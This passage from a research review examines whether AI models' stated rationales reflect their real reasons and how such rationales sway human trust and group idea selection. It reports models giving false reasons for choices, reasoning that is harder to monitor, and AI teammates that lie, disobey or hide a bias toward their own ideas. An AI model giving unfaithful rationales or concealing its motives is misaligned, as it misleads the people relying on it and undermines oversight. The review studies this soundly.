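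Models may also invent a reason when the options are about equally good. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models sometimes recognised that two candidates were equally qualified, but then picked one and gave a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. A group could reduce this risk by allowing its AI to call two ideas a tie.

The reasoning of newer models is not necessarily easier to monitor. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6.

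### Predicting the AI's next choice

Tests with planted cues work only on models that follow the cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models do this less often as they improve, so researchers learn less from these tests about the strongest models. Mayne and colleagues prefer to measure counterfactual simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

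Chen, Zhong and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4's stated reason did not match its answer to a related question. Asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because people in Muslim-majority countries seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. Similarly, if an AI says it dropped an idea because the idea needs new software, its teammates will expect it to drop other ideas that need new software.

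In one set of experiments, people read GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations and used them to predict how each model would answer related yes-or-no questions. Their predictions were right about 77 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent of the time for GPT-4. When the models had to justify the answer they had not chosen, accuracy fell from 83 to 38 percent, which suggests that the normal explanations carried information about the models' behaviour.

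Reasoning written before the answer was no better a guide to how the AI chooses than justification written afterwards. More plausible explanations did not lead to better predictions either (the correlation was about 0.02). A group therefore shouldn't assume that the AI's most plausible explanation best describes how it chooses.

These figures don't show how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers before and after reading its explanations. Accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, although people became much more confident. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but sometimes a persuasive detail led people to change a correct guess.

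Mayne and colleagues obtained better results with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement, for example about whether an employee would leave a company, and explained it. Other language models then predicted its answer to a case that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

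normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, for instance, that is 9 of a possible 30 points, or a gain of 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanation also helped by about 2 to 4 points more than one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This advantage is small, but it suggests that models have some information about their own choices that an outsider lacks.

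Between about 6 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models gave the wrong answer after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. This showed that the stated principle had not decided the first choice, which a reader could not have known from that choice alone.

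The difference between the two studies may be partly due to who made the predictions. Hong and Roth also had two language models make predictions, and explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison is rough, because the models' averages also cover explanations by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3, while people read only GPT-4's. People may therefore be missing useful information in the text. Gains also varied by type of question, averaging 43 percent for predicting diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues. Neither study included creative ideas, so it is uncertain how much an AI's reasons would help in predicting which ideas it will choose.

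### From reasons to motives

An AI's rationale is therefore useful as a prediction of its later choices. If the AI says it prefers cheap ideas, its teammates can check whether it chooses cheap ideas from the next list. The rationale is much weaker evidence that the AI had no other motive.

Suppose a teammate thinks there is a 0.30 probability that authorship affected the AI's choice, and the visible rationale does not mention authorship. In Young's experiments, the cue about an earlier choice appeared in only about 11 percent of the answers it had influenced. If the AI mentions authorship equally rarely when it matters, and 2 percent of the time when it doesn't, the omission lowers the probability only from 0.30 to 0.28. If the AI gives authorship as a reason, the probability rises to 0.70. Young's cue is a rough stand-in for authorship, but at any similarly low rate of mention, the omission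 would still be weak evidence that authorship had no effect.

Even if the AI mentioned authorship, that would show at most that the label affected its choice, since its prompt may tell it to defend its proposals. The group could remove that instruction and ask again. If the AI still picks its own idea more often when the idea carries its name, across many runs and several lists, the instruction was probably not the only cause.

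A new conversation can also remove the cause the group is looking for. The AI may have chosen the remote host because it had praised the plan twice earlier in the chat, and a clean list would not include that praise. To test this, the group would need to copy the whole conversation, delete only the two messages of praise, and ask the AI to choose again several times in each version.

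## When a stated rationale raises trust

An AI's teammates also use its rationale to decide whether its choice is a good one. A rationale that leaves out the real cause of the choice can still help them, because it may contain true information about the idea. How far it should change their minds depends on how likely the AI was to write it for a good choice, compared with a bad one. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

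odds that the AI is right = prior odds × P(this rationale | right) / P(this rationale | wrong)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 60 percent belief means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The fraction at the end is called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the AI recommends the rotating remote host, and a teammate thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the plan is among the group's best three ideas. The AI then adds a fluent paragraph about cost and fairness. A language model can write such a paragraph for almost any idea, so the likelihood ratio may be only 1.1. The odds then rise from 1.5 to 1.65, and the teammate's belief should rise to 62 percent. A teammate who takes the paragraph as a sign of careful thought might use a ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 4.5 and the belief to 82 percent. These numbers are illustrative.

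A ratio of 3 is sometimes reasonable, for example when the AI writes that the group's video software already has a setting for rotating the host, and a teammate looks and finds it. An AI defending a bad plan would less often have such a fact to offer. But the teammate has to check, because an invented setting would sound just as convincing.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They used hard science and mathematics problems from an engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument but mostly could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25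 people and saw something different alongside the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

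The ratio is the second column divided by the third. It is the likelihood ratio for someone who knows only that a participant accepted the answer. Even the highest ratio, 1.44, would raise that person's belief only from 60 to 68 percent.

People who read only an argument for the answer accepted more right answers, but also more wrong ones, than people who saw no explanation. People who read the model's full reasoning accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, which doesn't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that the full reasoning was also persuasive without being informative. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, though, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

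### When people know something the AI doesn't

Teammates often know things that the AI does not. For instance, the engineer may know that the meeting rooms have poor microphones, but nobody has typed this into the chat. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how an AI's reasons affect people's use of such private knowledge.

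In the study, 752 people acted as hiring managers. They first studied ten past hiring decisions. Then, for each new candidate, they decided alone whether to hire, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final decision. They earned money for each correct decision but did not learn which ones were correct.

For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI had the same ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, people also saw a rating of personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI lacked it. This rating mattered most in the formula that determined the right answers. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people on the first 20 candidates and less accurate on the next 20.

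Some participants saw no reasoning, some saw one line of reasoning and some saw three.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, private information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gain from private information, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People agreed with the AI less once they knew something it didn't. When they could see its reasoning, their agreement fell less and the extra information improved their accuracy less. Three lines of reasoning affected agreement about as much as one. In the first phase, brief reasoning increased agreement, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

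These results measure agreement, which is only a proxy for trust, although Chen and colleagues describe them as an increase in trust. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the differences suggest that the reasoning changed some decisions. It changed few, because a difference of four percentage points over 20 candidates is less than one decision per person.

The accuracy result is also not clear-cut. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two phases, and Chen and colleagues report that visible reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase. The smaller gain may therefore be due partly to a better start and only partly to people neglecting what they knew.

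The participants also read rewritten versions of Gemini's reasoning rather than the raw text. The researchers asked a model for an extensive version with three reasons supporting the decision and a brief version with a clear, unambiguous decision. This probably removed most of the doubts in the raw reasoning. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a one-sided case for a recommendation, and selection rationales are usually one-sided too.

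### Ratings of trust

The effect of explanations on people's reported trust in an AI depends on how researchers ask about trust. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters choosing headlines with help from AI assistants. The headlines came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, but the task resembles idea selection because a headline has no single right answer.

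Participants first rated their trust in each response separately. Average trust was close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between responses with a genuine explanation, a deliberately false one, or none. When participants then ranked some of the responses by trustworthiness, they put those with explanations above the one without, and genuine explanations above false ones.

However, the response without an explanation in that ranking began by claiming that the model had thought carefully, and participants commented that such claims made them trust a response less. The ranking therefore shows that people preferred reasons to a claim of careful thought. They might have ranked a headline without that claim higher. A group that sees one rationale from one AI is also in a situation more like the separate ratings, where explanations made no difference.

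In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people gave higher trust scores to a system that helps choose which settings to test next once it provided explanations, whether in rules, pictures or words. The study compared these scores with those from an earlier phase without explanations, so people may also have trusted the system more because they had got used to it.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found that people tend to trust AI systems more when the systems are more explainable. The correlation was significant but moderate, and Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability is neither the only influence on trust nor the main one. More trust also does not necessarily lead to better decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), another meta-analysis,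 found that people perform only a little better with explanations than with the AI's advice alone.

### Explanations without content

If people respond mainly to the presence of a reason, an empty one should work too. The idea comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), which asked people at a library copy machine to let a researcher go first. When the request was small, 60 percent agreed without a reason, 94 percent agreed when the researcher gave a real reason, being in a rush, and 93 percent agreed when the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

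Eiband and colleagues compared real and empty explanations in a simulated nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The app recommended salad for lunch anyway. Four people in each group with explanations chose it, but nobody in the group without them did. Trust ratings were similar in the two groups with explanations, and mostly higher than in the group without them.

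The groups were small, and the empty explanations still had some content. One included the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose salad after seeing the empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that claim.

Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Poyiadzi, 2025) describes one study in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human but not when people thought they came from a machine, and another in which they strongly increased agreement with an AI. Bad explanations can also reduce trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people guessed whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and fewer followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects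 of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

A larger experiment suggests that much of the effect comes from the advice itself. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people how true ten health statements were, showed them a verdict that supposedly came from an AI, and let them change their answers. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, a second also saw an implausible explanation (such as one about cats for a statement about humans), and a third saw the verdict with a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT.

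Averaged over the ten statements, 58 percent of people moved towards the AI's verdict when it came without an explanation, 60 percent when the explanation was implausible and 69 percent when it was plausible. An implausible explanation therefore made little difference, but a plausible one persuaded about one more person in nine, which could matter in a close vote. The AI gave wrong verdicts on five of the statements, and most people had been right about three of those before seeing its verdict. Verdicts without an explanation reversed none of these three majorities, those with implausible explanations reversed one, and those with plausible explanations reversed all three.

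How much people said they trusted the system was only weakly related to how far they changed their answers, and the link was even weaker when the explanations were plausible. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people can distrust a system and still think it has made a good point. A group would therefore learn little about whether its AI's reasons are swaying its members by asking them how much they trust the AI.

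### Explanations that people barely read

An explanation can persuade people by its content only if they read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some participants got no explanation, while others were shown which facts had counted most, through highlighting, a bar chart or a written text.

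In 44.8 percent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and any explanation. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 percent of people missed it. The researchers later decided they had hidden it too well. It also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on.

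Yet when the AI disagreed with them, people who saw text explanations switched to its answer more often. The texts multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 for people without AI experience (95 percent confidence interval about 2 to 22) and by roughly 1.8 for people with experience. The texts came from a later round of the study that used a different AI model, so the format may not be the only cause.

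People without AI experience who saw text explanations switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7 percent of the time when it was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.05. They barely distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones. People with experience switched 51.1 and 36.9 percent of the time, a ratio of 1.38. They distinguished the two better, but rejected about half of the AI's correct suggestions.

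### Why reasons persuade

A rationale might raise trust partly by helping people understand the choice. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) describes earlier research in which explanations build trust by letting people evaluate how a system decides. Better understanding alone should lead people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but in the health experiment, plausible explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

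People can also feel that they understand when they don't. Palod and colleagues asked whether each explanation helped people see how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 percent of the full reasoning. DeepSeek R1 produced the reasoning on the way to its answer, while a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged only 56 percent correctly.

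Signs of effort are another possible cause. In the hiring experiment, participants who saw no reasoning watched a spinner labelled "AI is thinking" for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear, so the wait alone cannot explain why brief reasoning increased agreement. However, an argument that appears word by word may look more like deliberation than a spinner does. People's rankings of the headlines suggest that simply claiming effort doesn't help.

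Length may be a more convincing sign. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were correct, and varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. In the hiring experiment, extensive reasoning had no such advantage over brief reasoning, perhaps because a yes-or-no decision cannot show a small rise in confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

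The effect of fluency is harder to isolate because fluent explanations often have better content too. ChatGPT's health explanations were both relevant and readable, so we can't tell from them which quality mattered. Researchers could test fluency separately by giving one group a rough note saying that the remote host plan costs nothing and another group a polished paragraph that makes only that point. If the paragraph persuaded more people, the difference would be due to the writing.

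Finally, people may accept a rationale because they already agree with its conclusion. In the student experiment, people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their first choice, and they almost never changed that choice. A researcher who measured only final agreement would count these cases as successful persuasion.

An AI in a group chat can also repeat reasons that its teammates have given. Suppose the engineer argues that the remote host plan costs nothing, and this argument has a likelihood ratio of 2. A teammate who began at 60 percent should now be at 75 percent. If the AI then repeats the argument without checking it, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the teammate should stay at 75 percent. A teammate who counts it as a second, independent reason will move to 86 percent.

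## When a stated rationale lowers trust

A rationale can also count against the choice it supports. Suppose the AI backs the rotating remote host because "rotation is a modern idea". A teammate who gave the plan a 60 percent chance of being among the best three may suspect that the AI had no better reason. If the AI is half as likely to write something this weak for a good choice as for a bad one, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. The odds then fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and the teammate's estimate falls to 43 percent.

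Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 such recommendations, 60 are good and 40 are bad. The AI gives a weak reason for 12 of the good ones and 16 of the bad ones, so 12 of the 28 with weak reasons are good, or 43 percent. Of the other 72, 48 are good, or 67 percent. A teammate who reads the reasons correctly will lose trust in some recommendations and gain trust in others, but their average trust will stay at 60 percent. Strong reasons therefore deserve extra trust only because the AI sometimes gives weak ones. If a developer made every rationale sound equally strong, teammates could no longer use the rationales to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

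People may not react in proportion to the evidence, though.

### Explaining disobedience and explaining a lie

An explanation can lower trust by confirming that the AI did something the listener condemns. In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) showed 156 people recruited through the website Prolific teamwork scenarios in which the teammate was either an AI or a human. They examined how the teammate's explanations for its actions affected participants' trust in it and how effective they thought the team was.

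An AI teammate's explanation of its behavior increased trust when it had disobeyed a human's order but reduced trust when it had lied to humans. Participants' gender and ethical framework also affected how they saw the AI teammates, and these effects differed between scenarios.

The difference may arise because orders can be mistaken, so an AI that explains why it ignored one may show that it was trying to help the team. An explanation for a lie confirms that the AI meant to deceive, and the listener has less reason to believe the explanation. However, the experiment measured trust and perceived effectiveness, so it does not establish what people concluded about the AI's intentions.

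The participants judged scenarios rather than working with the AI, so they had no shared history with it and nothing to lose if it misled them. A scenario can also make it obvious that the AI lied, while members of a real group would first have to find out. The result shows which explanations people say would damage their trust, but live teams may react differently.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that in earlier studies, lay users seemed open to an agent deceiving others if this was guaranteed to help the team. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes such a scenario, set in a building after an earthquake. A teammate asks why the participant is taking a roundabout route. The true explanation would have to list every place where rubble blocks the way, but the false claim that one particular door is blocked would also explain the route. Participants judged whether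 it was fine to give the false explanation because it worked better.

Such a guarantee may explain why people accepted the lie, but an AI in a brainstorm cannot offer one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that an agent may have wrong information or overlook something, so a lie it tells to help the team could do harm.

### Apologies and denials

Some researchers have studied live teams in which the AI accounts for its conduct after people already disapprove of it. *Towards Ethical AI* describes an experiment with forty teams, each with two people and an autonomous teammate. In each of three simulated missions, the autonomous teammate did something ethical or unethical and then apologised or denied it. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, reports that apologies failed to repair trust in a study of unethical AI teammates, even though the unethical AI made missions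 faster.

*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* reports similar findings from focus groups. People who had worked with a simulated AI teammate trusted it less after it violated ethical standards, and neither apologies nor denials restored their trust. Despite doubting its ethics, they could still have some trust in its ability to perform its tasks.

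These results are the closest evidence on whether people hear an AI's reasons as excuses, but they are only loosely related to that question. An apology gives no reason for a choice, and failing to restore trust is different from lowering it further.

The loss of trust may also be temporary. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* reports that unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust, but that trust in the AI had returned to its first-mission level by the third mission. An experiment that collects one rating after one scenario would miss this recovery.

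### Too much detail after a disappointing result

More information can lower trust when people dislike the result. Kizilcec (2016) got the idea in *How Much Information?* from a university class where some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The instructor's promise to adjust the grades statistically reassured students, but they were upset again when they saw both the original and adjusted grades.

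Kizilcec tested this in an online course where students graded one another's essays. An algorithm combined the grades and corrected for graders who were too harsh, too generous or inaccurate. The 103 students in the analysis each saw one of three versions of their results, assigned at random. The first gave only the grade. The second also explained how the algorithm had adjusted the grade to correct for bias. The third added the individual grades from other students and the adjustments to them.

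The students had also graded their own essays. Kizilcec treated a grade as disappointing if it was more than two points below the student's own. Trust was the average of four ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Shown to the student | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after a grade close to their own |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and method | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, method and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

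When students saw only their grade, the disappointed ones trusted the system much less than the others did. This gap disappeared when students also saw an explanation of the method, but it returned when they saw the individual grades as well. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, trust did not vary significantly with how much information they saw.

Kizilcec suggests that the extra numbers may have confused students or turned their attention from the fairness of the method back to the bad grade. Students did report understanding the system better when they saw only the method. Understanding was also one of the four ratings in the trust score, so part of the drop in that score may reflect confusion.

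The groups were small. Kizilcec tested the gap between disappointed and other students within each version, but did not directly test the fall from 3.72 to 2.77. The algorithm also computed grades with a statistical procedure, whereas a language model that picks ideas may not follow any fixed method. Still, the experiment used real grades that students cared about, which few studies of explanations do.

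A group could try to avoid overload by letting people ask for details. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes a study by Vered and colleagues in which operators trusted a system more and performed better when they requested information as needed than when they got it in a fixed sequence. Letting people ask may help less after a disappointing choice, because those who ask for every score may be the ones whose idea lost.

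Explanations are only one kind of information that an AI can share. *Modeling perceived information needs in human-AI teams* (Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues, 2025) used a factorial survey, which varies several features of a described situation to estimate the effect of each. Participants imagined teams whose AI shared different kinds of information, including explanations, help with teammates' work, updates on the situation and reminders of what the team knew. Updates and reminders had the strongest effects on participants' attitudes to the AI and on how well they thought the team shared an understanding of its work. This suggests that explanations may not be what teammates value most, though the survey does not show that they reduce trust.

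### Weak reasons and reasons that clash with what people know

An AI can lose trust by showing which parts of its answer are weak. In *Hide or Highlight* (2025), 148 people saw AI answers along with estimates of which parts were less factual. Some versions highlighted either the less factual or the more factual parts, while others removed the less factual parts or made them vague. People trusted the versions with removed or vague parts more than the highlighted ones, and did not think their quality was any lower.

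Removing a doubtful claim can make an answer more accurate, so some extra trust may be reasonable. Making the claim vague does not make it truer and makes the problem harder to see, whereas highlighting it shows people what to check. Teammates might therefore trust the AI less if it said that its figures for the remote host plan were guesses than if it wrote "at modest cost", although the admission would be more useful to them.

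People also don't reliably notice weak content. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of answers from systems that look up documents before responding. One answer in each pair was objectively better. Participants judged which answer they trusted, then judged the same pair again with an explanation added. Many preferred the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. The earlier experiments with bogus explanations for Eurovision predictions and senseless ones for image labels suggest that a reason lowers trust more when it is obviously poor.

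A reason may also contradict something the listener knows. For example, the AI might write that the remote host plan will work because the meeting rooms have good microphones, when the engineer knows they don't. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* argues that an explanation can succeed only if both sides share some knowledge and first discover what they share. This may be especially hard with an AI, which represents knowledge differently from people.

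The engineer should discard that reason and be more careful about anything else the AI writes about the rooms. The plan could still be good, since a rotating host might help even with poor microphones. Whether people distinguish a bad reason from a bad plan seems to be untested. In the hiring experiment with Gemini, the AI lacked a fact that people had, but the experiment did not test reasons that contradicted that fact.

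### When losing trust is the right response

In the experiment on exam problems, Palod and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer answers when they thought the explanation was unhelpful. This helped them because most answers with such explanations were wrong, compared with half of all answers in the experiment. An unhelpful explanation was therefore some evidence of a wrong answer, and the loss of trust was justified.

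However, Palod and colleagues warn that people's higher accuracy in these cases does not mean the explanations were better. Someone who rejects every answer will also score well if most are wrong. A loss of trust is justified only if the same kind of explanation comes with wrong answers more often than with right ones.

A lie affects more than one choice, because it makes the AI's later reasons less informative. Suppose an honest AI can point to a useful setting in the group's video software for 60 percent of good plans and 20 percent of bad ones, which gives the likelihood ratio of 3 from the earlier example. Now suppose the AI invents a setting half the time when none exists. It will then mention one for 80 percent of good plans and 60 percent of bad ones:

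(0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5) / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33

The same sentence should now raise a 60 percent belief only to 67 percent, instead of 82. If a teammate looks and finds the setting, the ratio returns to 3, because the teammate can only find it if it is real. A group that catches its AI lying can therefore still use the reasons it can verify.

Admitting doubt can also raise trust in the AI. If the AI writes that another idea impressed it nearly as much, its teammates should be less sure of this choice. But if it admits doubt mostly when its choices turn out to be poor, they have good reason to rely on it more in future. A single trust rating can't separate these two reactions.

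### Rejecting a colleague's idea and backing its own

None of these experiments had an AI choose among its teammates' ideas, so applying their results to idea selection is an inference. If the AI leaves the designer's remote host plan off the shortlist, she is in roughly the position of a student with a disappointing grade. A short account of how the AI compared all fourteen ideas might preserve her trust better than no explanation, but a table showing her plan in ninth place might undo the benefit.

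The AI's account would have to be true, though, because trust gained by describing a comparison it never made would be unjustified. The designer may also resent losing her plan whatever the reason, as the experiments on cuts would suggest. If the researcher, who has no stake in the plan, also finds the rationale weak, that is better evidence of a problem with the AI's choice.

When the AI backs its own idea, a faithful explanation could lower trust in it more than a misleading one. If the AI says "I rated this higher because it was labelled as mine", it admits to a bias that teammates may well condemn and that it could have hidden by writing about the idea's low cost. The group should trust that choice less after the admission, but it should not reward the AI for hiding the bias.

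If the group told the AI to choose the cheapest ideas and it chose a more expensive one, it might explain that the cheap ones excluded deaf colleagues. That would resemble explaining a disobeyed order, and it would probably help trust. If the AI had falsely claimed that remote staff requested its idea, explaining that it wanted to save time would probably hurt trust, because this would resemble explaining a lie.

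These effects concern trust in the AI. People can also lose trust in a colleague who discloses having used AI, which is a judgement about the person and how they did the work. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes newsrooms that told readers how and why they had used AI and what human oversight they kept, then asked how this made readers feel about the news. If the designer tells the group that an AI wrote her plan, her teammates may doubt her effort or skill, even if they think the AI's reasons for the plan are sound.

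## Whether explained recommendations lead to better selections

A group can trust an AI more after reading its reasons and still pick worse ideas. Researchers have to compare the ideas people choose with and without those reasons to find out whether the reasons improve the choice.

Earlier experiments on other kinds of decisions were discouraging. Bansal and colleagues (2021) reported that explanations led people to accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, and results were better in content-creation tasks.

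That standard is hard to meet. If a person judges 70 percent of ideas correctly, an AI judges 80 percent correctly and the two together judge 75 percent correctly, the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The main experiment on choosing ideas uses an easier standard and tests whether people decide better with the AI's help than without it.

### Screening health projects at MIT Solve

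In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 health innovations submitted to MIT Solve, a programme that gives social entrepreneurs funding and support. The screening produced 3,002 decisions. The 2024 version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, describes the procedure in detail.

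Screeners at MIT Solve advance a project only if its application is complete and intelligible and the project has reached at least the prototype stage, addresses the challenge, uses technology, and is good enough for an outside reviewer to spend time on. The staff regard completeness and overall quality as matters of opinion and the other three criteria as matters of fact.

The researchers gave GPT-4 examples of past decisions from MIT Solve, then had it judge each project on each criterion and write a rationale of around 200 words. GPT-4 also estimated the probability that the project met the criterion, and the researchers counted anything below 75 percent as a failure. They describe this threshold as somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions. With this threshold, the AI passed 20 projects and rejected 28.

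Each evaluator worked in two of three conditions, in random order. They either decided without a recommendation, saw the AI's verdict on each criterion, or saw the verdicts with rationales. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each project. Five rationales of 200 words would take about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so few evaluators can have read them all closely. Evaluators in every condition could also open an AI-written summary of the project, so some AI help was available even without recommendations.

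The 2024 version reports how often people's decisions matched the AI's:

| AI's verdict | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| All projects | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The recommendation alone accounts for most of the change. Adding a rationale raised overall agreement by only two percentage points and made no difference when the AI recommended passing a project. But when the AI rejected a project on a subjective criterion, people followed it 12 points more often if they could read its reasons. Evaluators with ties to MIT Solve responded much like the others.

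The table also shows that people were lenient on their own. They passed roughly 69 percent of the projects, including about 62 percent of those the AI rejected and 78 percent of those it passed, while MIT Solve's staff usually pass about half. A strict adviser could therefore have improved people's decisions just by making them reject more projects, even if it was not especially good at telling strong projects from weak ones.

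### How the conclusions changed

The 2024 figures measure only agreement with the AI. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said in an interview for ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that experts had evaluated all the projects, so the team could check whether participants had passed the good ones. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a 2026 article by the software company Okoone, puts the number of experts at four. A wrong rejection was a project that an evaluator turned down but the experts thought should advance, and a wrong pass was the reverse.

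The 2024 version focused on how people used the recommendations. It warned that a confident rationale could lead to uncritical acceptance, but its title was still a question about whether narrative AI had an advantage. *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of that version by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, at the first author's university, called recommendations with rationales "particularly effective", mainly because people followed them more often.

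Lane and colleagues (2025) compared the decisions with the experts' evaluations. People who received AI recommendations, with or without rationales, did better than people who received none. Rationales made people follow the recommendations more often but did not further improve their decisions, and the researchers reported some evidence that the rationales led people to reject more unconventional projects with high potential.

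The conclusion seems to have become less favourable again in 2026. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newest version as finding that recommendations without explanations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". The evaluators were the same 228 people, so the change comes from the analysis or its interpretation, not from a second experiment. The new finding also doesn't by itself show that recommendations work better without explanations. One condition can beat unaided people by a statistically significant margin while the other narrowly misses significance, even when the two hardly differ. Researchers have to compare the two directly, and the direct comparison in the 2025 version found no gain in quality from rationales.

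Wright also calls the participants experienced evaluators, but 156 of the 228 were university students or recent graduates. The other 72 were staff, reviewers and affiliates of MIT Solve.

The clearest sign that rationales can harm selection comes from cases where the AI was wrong. Ayoubi reported that when the AI rejected a project that the experts rated highly, evaluators overrode it 80 percent of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 40 percent of the time if they also saw a rationale.

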